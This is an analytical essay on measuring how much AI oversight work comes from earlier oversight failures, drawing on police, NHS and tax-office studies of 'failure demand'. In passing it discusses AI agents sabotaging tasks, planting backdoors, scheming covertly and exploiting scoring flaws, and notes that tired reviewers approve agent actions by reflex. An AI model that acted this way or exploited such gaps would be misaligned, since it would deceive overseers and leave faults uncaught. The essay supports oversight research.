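# Measuring how much AI oversight work is caused by earlier oversight failures

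## What failure demand means and what AI oversight work consists of

Failure demand is work that reaches a service because the service earlier failed to do something or did it wrong. Managers of call centres, councils and police forces use the term to separate this work from value demand, the work their service exists to do. The distinction also applies to checking AI systems, where a problem that one check misses can create work for someone else later.

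Suppose that an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, edits the code that decides who can open a company's customer records. A reviewer reads the change for twenty minutes and approves it, without noticing that it lets every contractor open every record. Three weeks later a contractor mentions this. One engineer spends two days finding and undoing the change, a second spends two days going through the access logs, and a security manager spends two days working out whom the company has to notify. At eight hours a day, that is 48 hours of work, nearly all of which would have been unnecessary if the reviewer had caught the fault. But the company may record both the twenty minutes and the 48 hours simply as oversight.

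The case is invented, but the lapse it starts with is easy to produce. In the experiments in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who missed a silent defect in an agent's work were often very confident in their assessment, and seeing the outcome of the previous round did not correct their confidence. A visible failure briefly made participants more attentive. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are too small to establish how fast attention fades.

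### Where the distinction comes from

The terms come from the British psychologist and management consultant John Seddon. In *NI 14 (‘Avoidable Contact’)*, Seddon (2009) traces them to the mid-1980s and a firm called Dec Direct, which sold computer equipment by telephone. The head of the firm wanted more revenue, and another consultant had proposed a bonus for large sales. Seddon expected a bonus to make the agents pursue big orders and treat other callers badly, so he suggested first finding out why customers rang. Three days of listening to calls showed that about half concerned poor service, because the wrong item had arrived, the bill made no sense or the equipment did not work. If the firm sent out the right goods, those calls would stop and the agents would have more time to sell.

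Seddon settled on a definition seven years later. Failure demand is demand that arises from "a failure to do something or do something right for the customer". Value demand is "what the service exists to provide", according to *John Seddon*, a page by his publisher, Triarchy Press. Walley, Found and Williams (2019), in *Failure demand*, give an example from council housing. A tenant's first call to ask for a plumber is value demand, and a second call to ask when the plumber is coming is failure demand.

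Seddon's consultancy has given more than one account of how the idea began. Vanguard's *Contact Centres* (2014) dates the breakthrough to the early 1990s, which fits the seven years. CX Central's *Failure Demand in Contact Centres*, written in the consultancy's voice, traces the idea to banks that moved telephone work out of their branches in the 1980s and saw the number of calls soar. Both accounts start with people ringing back because nobody had solved their problem the first time.

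A failure can be an omission or a mistake, so a check that nobody ran counts as well as one that somebody ran badly. Failure demand is still failure demand when staff handle it well. For example, when a caller asks how a planning application is getting on and receives a correct answer, staff tend to record the call as value demand because they dealt with it, but Seddon points out that in an ideal service the call would never have come. The work of the three people in the invented case is also failure demand, however skilfully they did it.

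Seddon attributes failure demand more to the design of the work than to the workers. When call-centre managers hold staff to a fixed handling time, staff close problems without solving them, and customers call again. A reviewer with a daily quota of approvals faces much the same pressure.

Oversight has no caller, so it is less clear who "the customer" in the definition is. *Could the concept of failure demand help improve the NHS?* (Turner, Wyatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in British health care, where the purpose of the service is less obvious than that of a call centre and can be argued over endlessly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable purpose for AI oversight, which it judges by whether harm from an AI system becomes less likely and less severe. The customers are then the people who depend on that protection, and an item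 of work is failure demand if an earlier lapse in that protection caused it.

### Other kinds of unwanted demand

A service can have unnecessary work for reasons other than its own errors. *Managing Demand*, Randle and Kippin's report on local public services in England, distinguishes five types of demand. Morris and Walley (2021) define each type in one line in *Implementing failure demand reduction as part of a demand management strategy*. The AI oversight examples in the table are invented.

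| Type | Where the demand comes from | Example in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Errors or poor processes | An investigation into a fault that a reviewer approved |
| Avoidable | Behaviour that people could change | Engineers ask for approval of changes that need none |
| Excess | A service that provides more than people need | Two teams review the same low-risk output |
| Preventable | Causes that someone could have removed earlier | Repeated alerts about a habit that a small change in training would have removed |
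| Co-dependent | Dependence that the service unintentionally reinforces | Developers stop testing agents' code because reviewers will do it |

The types overlap, as Randle and Kippin acknowledge, and organisations use the labels differently. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, calls demand "avoidable" when another channel would meet the need better, such as when someone phones to report dumped rubbish but could use an app. The UK government used "avoidable contact" to mean failure demand itself. According to Morris and Walley, Seddon does not accept that the wider approach to managing demand is consistent with the original method.

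Failure demand is more useful as a measure of AI oversight if it includes only work that exists because an earlier piece of oversight was missing or went wrong. Turner and colleagues discuss a wider definition in health care, which would include illness from smoking or pollution because society failed to prevent it. They reject it because it would take in virtually all health care and leave nothing to compare. An equally wide definition would make the measure useless for AI. A perfectly trained model would set off no justified alerts and need no corrections, so one could call every alert a failure of training and all oversight failure demand.

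### The stages of AI oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when their judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. This work happens at different speeds. In their hospital examples, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer watches for drift (a gradual change in how well the model performs) across many cases and eventually retrains the model, and a compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining. At a company that develops and uses AI, oversight runs from training through release to daily use. Each stage produces its own kinds of oversight items, which are countable pieces of oversight work.

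The first checks take place during training, when a model learns from data. Staff watch large training runs for signs of failure and step in during the run. This monitoring relies on rules of thumb, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for tracking how far AI takes over the work of building AI. Staff also review data and training logs, and investigate when a result looks odd.

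Oversight work before release includes evaluation and red-teaming. Evaluators test what a model can do and how it tends to behave, for instance whether it sabotages tasks or exploits flaws in how its trainers score it. Red-teamers attack the system to make it misbehave. Some red-teaming tests the checks themselves. Chan and colleagues propose instructing an AI system to spoil an experiment or plant a backdoor, then measuring the percentage of such acts that the company's oversight detects. Each finding creates further work items, because someone has to repair the fault and someone has to test the repair.

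Once people are using the system, much of the monitoring is automated. The non-profit Partnership on AI describes monitors that track an agent's behaviour in real time, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or refer the matter to a person. Each referral is an item, and someone has to decide whether the alert points to a real problem or is a false alarm, set off by acceptable behaviour.

People also review what agents produce, such as code changes and data analyses, and approve or deny their permission requests. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides agent oversight into auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time, and steering. Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), studied 86 deployed agent systems and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. How much review a system needs can be hard to predict from its accuracy. In another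 study cited there, two systems differed by 0.3 points in unaided accuracy, but to reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the other at 29.6%.

Incident response begins when something has gone wrong, or nearly has. Staff contain the damage, find and fix the cause, and write down what happened. Chan and colleagues want a record of any attempt by an AI system to subvert a company's own research, covering the attempted action, its context and severity, how the company detected it, and why it occurred. A single incident can produce dozens of work items across several teams. The incident in the invented case occupied three people.

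Exceptions are the least visible stage. A company's rules determine which actions an AI system may take alone and which need a person's approval, and Chan and colleagues recommend that companies keep lists of these permissions. When a rule blocks someone's work, they can file an exception request. Another person then has to judge the request and perhaps check later whether the exception is still justified.

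Items at the same stage can be of different types. A code review may be the first look at new work or the third look at work that two earlier reviewers passed.

### Oversight demand, capacity and the gap

Chan and colleagues offer the closest existing vocabulary for the total amount of this work. They write about AI research and development only, but their terms apply to other uses of AI with little change. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight a process needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to supply it: enough expertise to understand the process, and the staff time and tools to control it. The *oversight gap* is a subtraction:

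oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

The second term is oversight achieved rather than oversight capacity, because a company that has the people and tools may still skip the checking to save money or out of negligence.

More automation could raise or lower both the demand for oversight and the capacity to provide it. Demand rises if AI systems make more errors than people do, if they produce more code and experiments per hour, or if each decision carries higher stakes. It falls if more capable systems make fewer errors. Capacity grows if AI tools help with checking, and shrinks if researchers no longer know their own code well enough to spot faults.

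All these causes of demand are counted in one total, which includes both reviews of new code and repeat reviews done because the first one missed something. The metrics Chan and colleagues propose would not fully separate the two. Their time-tracking metric would separate hours spent reviewing AI outputs from hours spent debugging them, but it would not show whether an earlier check had missed the bug. Another metric would identify escapes, which are problems that passed a check meant to catch them. For a sample of AI-generated outputs, companies would log whether a person had reviewed each one and whether any defect surfaced during review, after review or in production. However, this metric would count defective outputs, not the work that followed from them.

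The omission matters because a gap in oversight one month can create demand for oversight the next. The company suddenly needed 48 hours of oversight because the reviewer had failed to achieve it in twenty minutes.

Suppose two companies each spend 1,000 hours a month on oversight, with 900 hours going to first-time checks and 100 to the consequences of earlier misses. A year later, each spends 2,000 hours. The first company uses twice as much AI, and both kinds of work have doubled, to 1,800 and 200 hours. The second spends 1,000 hours on each. The failure share, which is the proportion of oversight work that is failure demand, is still 10% at the first company but has risen to 50% at the second. More reviewers would help the first company, but the second has more to gain from learning why its checks miss so much.

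*Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) defines a related idea in software engineering, "oversight burden", as all the effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating what AI produces. The burden includes both first reviews and repairs after failed reviews, so a rise in the total could come from either.

### Whether oversight scales badly

Tracking failure demand could help reveal oversight that scales badly. Some growth in oversight work is expected as companies use more AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats as decisive whether a safeguard changes the growth rate of the supervisory load or only its level. The share of oversight work that is failure demand bears on the growth rate. If checks miss a steady fraction of problems, and the problems stay equally common and take the same amount of work to repair, failure demand grows in step with first-time work and the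 share stays flat. If the share climbs as models become more capable, or as companies deploy more of them, each new unit of checking leads to more repair work than the last.

The share of oversight work caused by earlier failures could plausibly rise. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can review them and repeated approval requests wear down scrutiny until reviewers approve by reflex. Tired reviewers miss more problems, which return as incidents and take time away from reviewing. But the share could also fall, since better models may make fewer errors and better tools may catch more of them. It could also look healthy while oversight was getting worse, because problems that nobody finds create no work.

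There is little evidence on how much of a service's work is failure demand, or on whether that share grows over time. Some services outside AI have measured it, and Morris and Walley put it at 30% of the actions that followed from a sample of non-urgent incidents at one English police force. Turner and colleagues raise the possibility that the share is growing in the NHS, as one explanation of why more money has not bought proportionally better results, but they add that nobody has tested this. There appears to be no published figure for the share of AI oversight work caused by earlier failures, and no data on how that share is changing.

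## How public services measured failure demand and what they found

In 2017 Gloucestershire Constabulary, a police force in the west of England, counted how much of its non-urgent work came from its own earlier failures. The force served about 600,000 people, handled about 157,000 incidents a year and had 16% fewer employees than in 2010. It could not expect more officers, so it looked for work it could stop creating.

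### How the Gloucestershire police counted

The force appointed one of its own staff to work with an academic from the Open University. They sampled 534 incidents from the first two weeks of February 2017 that call handlers had originally graded as non-urgent, and balanced the sample across days of the week and times of day. Morris and Walley say this fortnight was chosen because it avoided periods like Christmas, when antisocial behaviour rises. The incidents were also old enough that most should have closed, but recent enough for the assessors to question the people who had handled them.

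In March, twelve officers from a wide range of roles assessed the sample part time over two weeks. Their training used examples of failure demand from other sectors. After the first batch, they discussed which kinds of police work qualified, and at the end of each session they added examples to the list. The working definition therefore grew during the count, and Morris and Walley do not say whether the officers reassessed the first batch.

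For each incident, one officer listened to the recording of the original call, read the logs, and traced what the police did next and how the matter ended. The officer then recorded 67 details on a form, including the urgency grade, the resources the police used, the number of repeat visits or other avoidable tasks, and the service the caller should ideally have received. *Service quality in policing* (Walley and Jennison-Phillips, 2018), an earlier paper on the same project, reports that a complicated incident could take an hour to assess.

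All twelve officers also assessed the same five incidents, to test whether they applied the form consistently. The less experienced officers varied more in how they graded urgency, but officers did not differ in how they assessed repeated activity. That is encouraging, although five incidents are too few to show how often they would have disagreed across the whole sample.

The officers recorded up to two services that each incident really needed, such as advice, an investigation or reassurance. These came to 815 necessary actions. They then counted the extra actions, such as a caller ringing to ask when the police would arrive, a caller reporting the same unsolved problem again, or an officer visiting someone who was out. There were 353 of these, which gives the failure share:

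353 ÷ (815 + 353) = 353 ÷ 1,168 ≈ 30%

The extra actions came from 168 incidents, or 32% of the sample. Each of these caused one to seven extra actions, and the average was 2.1.

The worst case began when a shop assistant approached a suspected shoplifter, who assaulted her and fled, leaving a handbag that contained identification. The police did not arrive before the shop closed, and did not collect the bag for more than a week. The suspect came back twice to ask for it, and the staff had to call the police each time. Eleven days after the assault, the police had collected no evidence and arrested nobody.

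The assessors judged that the police had met callers' needs in 58% of the incidents with failure demand and 76% of the others. This fits the idea that failure demand is a sign of poor service, but the assessors were officers and did not ask the callers. Difficult incidents may also take more attempts and leave people less satisfied, whatever the police do.

The 30% figure is somewhat broader than failure demand in the strict sense. Some of the extra work arose because another agency had not done its job. The officers' list of avoidable work also included dealing with matters that were not police business, which counts as excess demand in Randle and Kippin's scheme.

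### What the force changed

Much of the extra work came from the way the control room ranked calls. Call handlers used five grades to decide how long each incident could wait, and often postponed matters they could have settled on the telephone. The assessors thought 55% of the incidents could have ended with the first call.

Grading these incidents by urgency did not get the more urgent ones a faster response. Walley and Jennison-Phillips report that the police responded within an hour to 33% of the incidents that required it, but to 42% of those that could wait four hours. Nearly a third of the one-hour incidents took more than twelve hours. Once officers had missed the one-hour target, they had less reason to hurry, and staff often regraded the incident as non-urgent, while the delay gave the caller good reason to ring again.

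In July 2018 the force replaced the five grades with six ways of resolving an incident. A call handler could send someone as an emergency, send someone as a priority, arrange a remote investigation, pass the incident to a neighbourhood team, settle it during the first call, or hand it to another agency. Handlers now had to work out how to solve the problem, whereas before they had mainly decided how long it could wait. The force also adjusted staffing and set up a team to resolve incidents remotely.

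In the first full month, the police dealt with 43% of incidents remotely or at first contact, up from 26% in the same month a year earlier. Scheduled visits fell by 65%. A superintendent gave further estimates in a testimonial for *Improving the police forces’ public demand management by using failure demand analysis*, The Open University's case study of the research's benefits. The share of calls with delayed attendance had fallen from 82% to 52%, and the force believed it had halved wasted repeat calls and visits.

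That last figure is the force's internal estimate. Morris and Walley do not give a second failure share to compare with the original 30%, so the evidence is stronger for a change in how the police responded than for a fall in failure demand. They also note that non-urgent demand was already declining, and they do not credit their work with the decline.

Staff also worked around the new system. At busy times, the remote team often only recorded incidents and passed them to local investigators, so some of the apparent saving was work shifted to those investigators.

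The 534 cases all came from incident records, so they left out the many control room calls that never became incidents. When the force later examined these as well, it found that 19.5% of calls on its non-emergency lines came from people trying to reach an officer or get an update on an existing matter. In response, it corrected staff telephone numbers and made sure officers left their contact details with victims.

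### Why health care is harder to measure

The police could listen to a recording of the first call. In British primary care (mainly family doctors' practices), Walley and colleagues found that nobody routinely recorded the demand that practices failed to meet. Staff logged the appointments that took place, but many practices did not log calls from people who gave up because no appointment was available.

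In March 2015, Walley and colleagues brought together 90 experts in health care management to discuss the previous winter's crisis in emergency care, and 22 participants later sent data. The researchers also used interviews with 15 patients who had long-term heart or lung conditions. They looked at what happened when people could not see a GP, but did not calculate what share of overall demand was failure demand.

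Some of this demand reappeared at NHS 111, a telephone line for urgent medical problems. Between 45% and 55% of its calls ended with advice to see a GP or another primary care service, although the caller had probably rung because none was available. Calls to 111 surged when practices closed over Christmas, and more callers hung up before anyone answered. Some practices also held back appointments for same-day requests, which could make demand look more urgent than it was, because a patient willing to wait a week had to ask for an urgent slot.

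One patient became unwell after heart surgery and went to an emergency department on a helpline's advice. Four days later, his GP practice had no record of the visit. If a failure in one organisation causes extra work in another, there may be nothing in either organisation's records to connect the two.

Turner and colleagues, writing for the Strategy Unit, an NHS research team, describe a GP-led analysis of 599 consultations at one large practice. The analysts attributed 19% of the consultations to system failures such as ineffective processes. Turner and colleagues do not name the practice or the analysts, and they question how far the result applies elsewhere.

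A study by James and colleagues compared patients who had waited more than 18 weeks for planned treatment with similar people who were not waiting. The waiting patients used significantly more health care. Those on one list for respiratory treatment had nearly 8,000 additional hospital and specialist contacts in a year. This method can estimate the extra work without anyone judging which appointments were avoidable, but it depends on finding a similar comparison group.

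Turner and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed researchers and practitioners, and held a roundtable with clinicians and managers. They found wide agreement that failure demand exists in the NHS, but little empirical evidence of how much there is. People also use the term without a shared definition, so attempts to quantify it are "rarely measuring the same thing". Even with an agreed definition, hindsight would make failure demand hard to measure, because a missed chance to help a patient can look obvious later even if the clinician lacked the necessary information at the time.

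### Why the published shares range from 19% to 90%

The percentages in the table differ partly because the services differ, and partly because people counted different things.

| Service | Published share | What the share measures | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GP practice | 19% | Consultations caused by system failures | GPs |
| Gloucestershire police | 30% | Extra actions after non-urgent incidents | Officers from the force |
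| UK tax authority, 2023-24 | 72% | Telephone calls, including those caused by customers' errors | The tax authority |
| Financial services | 20–60% | All customer demand | Seddon |
| Councils and police forces | Up to 80–90% | "Avoidable and unnecessary" demand | Seddon |

Much of the tax authority's high figure comes from its broad definition of failure demand. The National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024) reports that HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) includes calls caused by its own mistakes or delays, but also calls from customers who had made an error or wanted to know how a case was progressing, even when HMRC was still within its target time. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2025), Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, said that HMRC also includes some calls from people who could theoretically have found the answer online. He called these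 conversations essential to helping people pay the right tax. A narrower definition might count many of these calls as value demand.

The measured share of failure demand depends on the unit counted, even when the definition stays the same. The Open University reports "up to 38%" for the Gloucestershire project because it counts 60 avoidable items among every 160 items of work generated by 100 incidents. This apparently treats each incident as one necessary item, however many services the caller needed. On that basis, the published counts give 353 ÷ (534 + 353), or 40%. The lower figure of 30% comes from counting all 815 necessary services separately. Neither calculation is wrong, but a reader who saw only the percentages might think the police had become better or worse.

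None of these shares measures staff time. In the invented case of the agent that opened customer records to every contractor, counting items might give one review and three repair tasks, one per person, for a failure share of 75%. Counting hours would give a share of about 99%, because the review took 20 minutes and the repair took 48 hours.

The people who measure failure demand may also have an interest in the result. Seddon's consultancy sells a method for removing it. Walley and colleagues call his figures for financial services, councils and police forces "a bold claim", and the highest is an upper limit, not an average. HMRC wants customers to use its website, so a high estimate of avoidable calls supports its plans. Officers who assess their own force might be more lenient, but they also know where to look for wasted work.

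Changes over time are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC's failure demand share rose from 65% in 2018-19 to 72% in 2023-24. But Lord Livermore said in his answer that no figures exist for years before 2022-23, so the 65% may not be comparable with the 72%.

In the later figures, failure calls rose as a share of all calls but not in number. The table multiplies the percentages in the written answer by call volumes from the National Audit Office's report, its press notice *Taxpayers let down by poor HMRC customer service*, and *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26*, an article by ICAEW, the accountants' professional body. The 2023-24 volume is an estimate from eleven months of data.

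| Year | Calls | Failure share | Failure calls | Other calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-23 | 38.0 million | 70% | 26.6 million | 11.4 million |
| 2023-24 | 36.5 million | 72% | 26.3 million | 10.2 million |
| 2024-25 | 33.5 million | 76% | 25.5 million | 8.0 million |

Failure calls fell by about a million, but other calls fell by more than three million, so failure calls made up a larger share of the total. Something similar could happen at an AI company that automated its simplest first-time reviews and stopped counting them. The share of its reviews caused by earlier failures would rise even if its remaining reviewers missed no more than before.

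### National Indicator 14

The largest attempt to measure failure demand lasted about eighteen months. In 2008, after a pilot, the UK government told English councils to report "avoidable contact" under a measure called National Indicator 14. Councils began counting in October 2008 and were to report their first results in April 2009.

Walley and colleagues list the five kinds of contact that the official guidance told councils to count:

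- a resident asks the council to explain an unclear letter or message;
- staff send a resident to the wrong department or number;
- a resident has to give several departments the same information, such as a new address;
- a resident chases progress, for instance after a missed appointment;
- a resident gets in touch again because staff closed a request before finishing the work.

These categories are fairly concrete, but councils still had to decide which contacts belonged in them. *NI14: Help or Hindrance?*, a survey of the local government debate, listed obstacles that included weak guidance, training costs, computer systems that could not exchange data, and departments that did not share information. Many councils also had no budget for fixing the problems they found.

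Even the official descriptions differed on how to calculate the indicator. The title of the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *NI 014* dataset page defines it as the proportion of contact with little or no value to the customer, but the summary below describes it as total contacts as a percentage of the requests that the council resolved. Suppose residents contact a council 150 times about 100 requests, all of which it resolves, and 50 of the contacts were avoidable. The indicator would be 33% under the title's definition and 150% under the summary's.

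In March 2010 the government quietly removed the indicator. Its main public reasons were technical difficulties with collecting the data and the cost of reporting. Walley and colleagues add that some council staff were reluctant to report accurately, and that people doubted whether councils gained much from it. Another dataset page, the Cabinet Office's *NI 014*, lists data for 2008/09 only. Counting began halfway through that financial year, so the data can cover at most six months of contact.

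People who studied the indicator disagree about what to learn from it. Seddon argued that councils should have taken occasional snapshots of demand, because continuous reporting encourages managers to perfect the reports instead of addressing the causes of the demand. Morris and Walley also blame the decision to take one measure out of a wider method for redesigning services. Walley and colleagues agree that failure demand should not be a performance metric, but they question removing the indicator, because that took away the pressure on managers to find out why people were contacting them. They also see a case for tracking demand over time, since an epidemic or a change in ambulance routes can alter it between snapshots.

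### Practices that an AI team could copy

An AI team could begin as the Gloucestershire police did, by sampling finished work from an ordinary period. It might avoid the two weeks after a model release, when alerts and exception requests could be unusually frequent. The team should probably wait more than a month before assessing the sample, because a fault in an agent's code may stay hidden for much longer than an unanswered call to the police.

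The assessors should start from the original evidence. For a code review, they would open the agent's log, the change the reviewer saw and the reviewer's comments, then follow the later repairs and incident tasks. A ticket marked "resolved" would be weak evidence, since the council staff who closed requests too early could have marked those as resolved too. To limit hindsight bias, the form should have separate fields for what the reviewer could have known at the time and what people discovered afterwards.

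The police were right to build a list of examples from their own work, but an AI team could do this on a trial batch and settle the list before starting the real count. Several assessors should score some of the same oversight items without seeing one another's answers, and using more than five such items would make the comparison more useful. At least one assessor could come from outside the team that did the original checking.

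For each sampled item, the form should record the work that was needed, the extra work, and the hours spent on each. The team can then report the failure share by items and by hours, along with the totals behind it. If the team later redesigns a check, it should repeat the count to get the before-and-after comparison missing from the Gloucestershire results.

Finally, the team should look for oversight work that never enters its records. An engineer who messages a reviewer three times to ask about an exception request is much like the callers who rang the police for an update. Each message may take just a few minutes, but a sample drawn only from the ticket system would miss them all.

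## Deciding which oversight work counts as failure demand

A finished ticket shows what someone did and how long it took, but not whether the work should have been necessary, which depends on the purpose of the oversight. Managers who use Seddon's Vanguard Method therefore define a service's purpose from the citizen's point of view before they sort demand into value demand and failure demand. *Using the Vanguard Method to explore demand and performance in people-centered services* (2020) describes how managers on a university course applied this to their own services, such as social care and housing advice. What mattered to users often differed from what the organisation thought its purpose was. One immigration lawyer had thought only about clients' legal status, not about problems they might also have with housing, money or mental health.

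An oversight team can make a similar mistake if it comes to see its purpose as clearing the review queue. An approval that lets a fault through would then look like a success. The purpose that Gaube and colleagues propose, making harm less likely and less severe, avoids this mistake but is too broad for judging a single item. Auditors deal with the same difficulty by giving each check its own target. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a US standard for auditing companies' controls over their financial reporting, calls this target a control objective. In the invented case of the contractors, the objective of the code review might be to ensure that no change gives anyone access to customer records without approval from the person responsible for those records.

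The objective should also cover speed if speed matters. Gaube and colleagues allow for secondary goals such as efficiency alongside safety. Suppose a company promises a decision on every code change within two days. An engineer who asks for news after five days is responding to a missed deadline. If the engineer asks after one day, Turner and colleagues would call this an unmet expectation, which they distinguish from an unmet need.

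### Model failure and oversight failure

Gaube and colleagues distinguish the task layer, where an AI system does a job, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that job and intervene. One of their examples is a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. If the tool misses a bleed and a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses then finds it, the task layer has failed but the oversight layer has worked.

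An error caught at its first review therefore creates value demand, even if the mistake is absurd and correcting it takes all day. If the error passes that review and returns as an incident, it creates failure demand. In the contractors' case, the agent's faulty edit was a model failure, but the 48 hours of work count as failure demand because the reviewer's approval of that edit was an oversight failure.

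Oversight can also fail when the model has done nothing wrong. A reviewer might misread a correct change and order a rewrite, which another engineer then has to reverse. Conversely, a model failure can cause an incident without an oversight failure, if no reasonable check would have caught it.

The failure share is therefore a poor measure of model quality. A bad model with excellent reviewers would create a lot of oversight work, but almost none of it would be failure demand.

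### Three questions for each item

There appears to be no published rule for sorting AI oversight work in this way. A workable rule could ask three questions about each item:

1. Does the item trace to an earlier oversight step or rule, including a step that someone should have taken but did not?
2. Did that step or rule fall short of its objective?
3. Would the item have arisen anyway?

An item gets the code "failure" if it is linked to an earlier oversight step, that step didn't do its job, and the item would not have arisen anyway. If any of these conditions is false, the code is "value". If the evidence is too thin to decide, the code is "undetermined".

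Sometimes only part of the work in an item would have been needed without the oversight failure. If the reviewer had caught the contractors' error, someone would still have had to correct the code, which might have taken ten minutes, but nobody would have had to search the access logs or work out whom to notify. The repair item is still classified as "failure", but the assessor can enter ten minutes as needed work and the rest as extra.

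"Undetermined" is for items with missing evidence, and assessors should look for more evidence before they use it. *How do studies assess the preventability of readmissions?* (Kneepkens, Brouwers and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 48 studies of patients who returned to hospital after discharge. In one study, reviewers judged from the medical records whether each return was preventable, then saw the results of interviews. The interviews added new information in 31% of cases and changed the verdict in 12%. A short conversation with the original reviewer of an oversight item might also add information or change the verdict.

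Work gets the code "value" if no oversight failure caused it, even if it is pointless. This includes excess demand, such as a needless second review, so a team that wants to get rid of excess demand has to count it separately.

### Narrow and wide readings

A check can fall short because it was poorly carried out or poorly designed, and the PCAOB defines both cases. A deficiency in operation exists when a well-designed control does not work as designed, or when the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do so. A deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or when a control would miss its objective even if everyone followed it.

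A narrow reading of failure demand counts only work caused by deficiencies in operation, while a wide reading also counts work caused by deficiencies in design. Suppose the company's procedure told reviewers to check who would gain access to customer records, and the reviewer in the contractors' case did not. The resulting work is failure demand on both readings. If the procedure only told reviewers to read the change and confirm that it passed its tests, the reviewer followed it, and the work is failure demand only on the wide reading.

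The narrow reading is easier to apply because assessors can compare what happened with a written procedure. But it favours companies with vague procedures, because there are fewer specific instructions to depart from.

The wide reading is closer to Seddon's view that failure demand comes mainly from the design of the work. The Open University course *Capacity and demand management* describes an analysis of 1,200 calls to a council housing service, 80% of which were failure demand. Repair crews kept arriving when tenants were out, or leaving with the job unfinished. The council's cost controls limited the crews' spare parts, required too many sign-offs and fixed their schedules too rigidly. The crews were probably following the rules much of the time, so the narrow reading could have missed much of the problem.

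However, the wide reading requires assessors to decide what an adequate design would have been, and they may disagree. Reporting the failure share on both readings shows how much it depends on that judgement and helps a team choose a remedy. If 20 of 200 items count as failures on the narrow reading and another 50 count only on the wide one, the shares are 10% and 35%. Perfect compliance with the existing procedures would then leave most of the failure demand in place.

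Reporting both shares also prevents a misreading when procedures change. Suppose all 50 of those design failures arose because the procedure never mentioned access to records. The company adds an instruction to check access, which prevents 25 of the failures in the next period. The other 25 still happen because reviewers skip the check, so the narrow reading now includes them too. If nothing else changes, there are 175 items and 45 failures under either reading, so the wide share falls from 35% to 26% and the narrow share rises from 10% to 26%. A team that tracked only the narrow share might conclude that the new instruction had made oversight worse.

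### Eight cases

The cases in the table are invented. "Both" means that the code is the same on the narrow and wide readings.

| Item | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer finds a fault in an agent's code and sends it back | Value (both) | The first check worked |
| Staff run a routine regression test, which checks after each update that old faults have not returned | Value (both) | Staff would run it after any update |
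| A second team independently reviews a safety argument, as planned | Value (both) | The plan required it, whatever the first team found |
| Staff rerun an evaluation because someone ignored the set-up instructions and left the model without its tools | Failure (both) | The first run did not measure what it was meant to measure |
| A new model has a dangerous ability that earlier models lacked, so staff write tests for it | Value (both) | The work does not trace to an earlier lapse |
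| An engineer asks about an approval that is three days overdue | Failure (both) | The reviewer missed the company's deadline |
| Reviewers catch the same model defect a thousand times, and the company has no procedure for reporting patterns | Value (narrow); later catches are failure (wide) | Each review worked, but nobody was responsible for removing the cause |
| Staff investigate a fault in old code, but the logs of what the reviewer saw have expired | Undetermined (both) | Nobody can tell whether the review fell short |

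A planned second review is value demand even when it finds many problems, because its purpose is to find what others missed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an example. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a published safety case, Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on it.

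The reviewers found that the safety case did not define "severe harm". They also disputed its premise that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause such harm. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying faulty code, although nobody had hidden anything.

The four person-months were value demand, but any work that followed from the findings would need to be coded separately. If an internal reviewer should have insisted on a definition of severe harm, the time spent adding one later would be failure demand. A second review would also be failure demand if a company ordered it only because the first reviewer had skipped half the evidence.

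How to code the rerun of the invalid evaluation depends on why the first run went wrong. If the instructions never told staff to confirm that the model's tools were working, the rerun is failure demand only on the wide reading. If a cloud provider's outage interrupted a properly prepared run, the rerun is value demand, because no oversight step fell short. The Gloucestershire officers might have counted it as failure demand, since Walley and Jennison-Phillips report that the officers' total included some failures by other agencies. If an AI team does the same, its total will include its suppliers' failures as well as its own.

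Work on the new ability is harder to classify if the company's policy required staff to test for it before release and nobody did. The late tests are still value demand because staff would have had to run them anyway. Emergency meetings and temporary restrictions on users are failure demand, since they would not have been necessary if staff had tested on time.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks across many outputs and changes the system so that a fault stops occurring. In the case of the defect that reviewers catch a thousand times, real-time oversight succeeded each time but systemic oversight failed. Randle and Kippin would call the repeated work preventable demand. It is also failure demand if oversight was partly meant to spot such patterns and the developers could have corrected the defect.

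The early catches remain value demand, because nobody can see a pattern in the first few. If each catch takes three minutes, a thousand take 50 hours. Suppose a reasonable process would have identified the pattern by the 20th catch and removed the defect by the 100th. The first 100 catches are value demand and the other 900, or 45 of the 50 hours, are failure demand. If the company had required reviewers to report patterns and nobody had done so, those 900 would also count as failure demand on the narrow reading. If the developers had tried to remove the defect and could not, all thousand catches would be value demand.

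Incidents, red-team findings and exception requests need more detailed classification rules, because several checks may have missed the same problem, or an oversight rule may have blocked the wrong thing.

### Whether the boundary is too vague

Turner and colleagues doubt that anyone can draw a precise boundary around failure demand in health care. Patients often need several appointments before a doctor can identify an illness, and telling these appointments apart from failure demand takes judgement. They suggest that such questions may have no final answer, and that the concept is more useful for starting an investigation than for producing a number.

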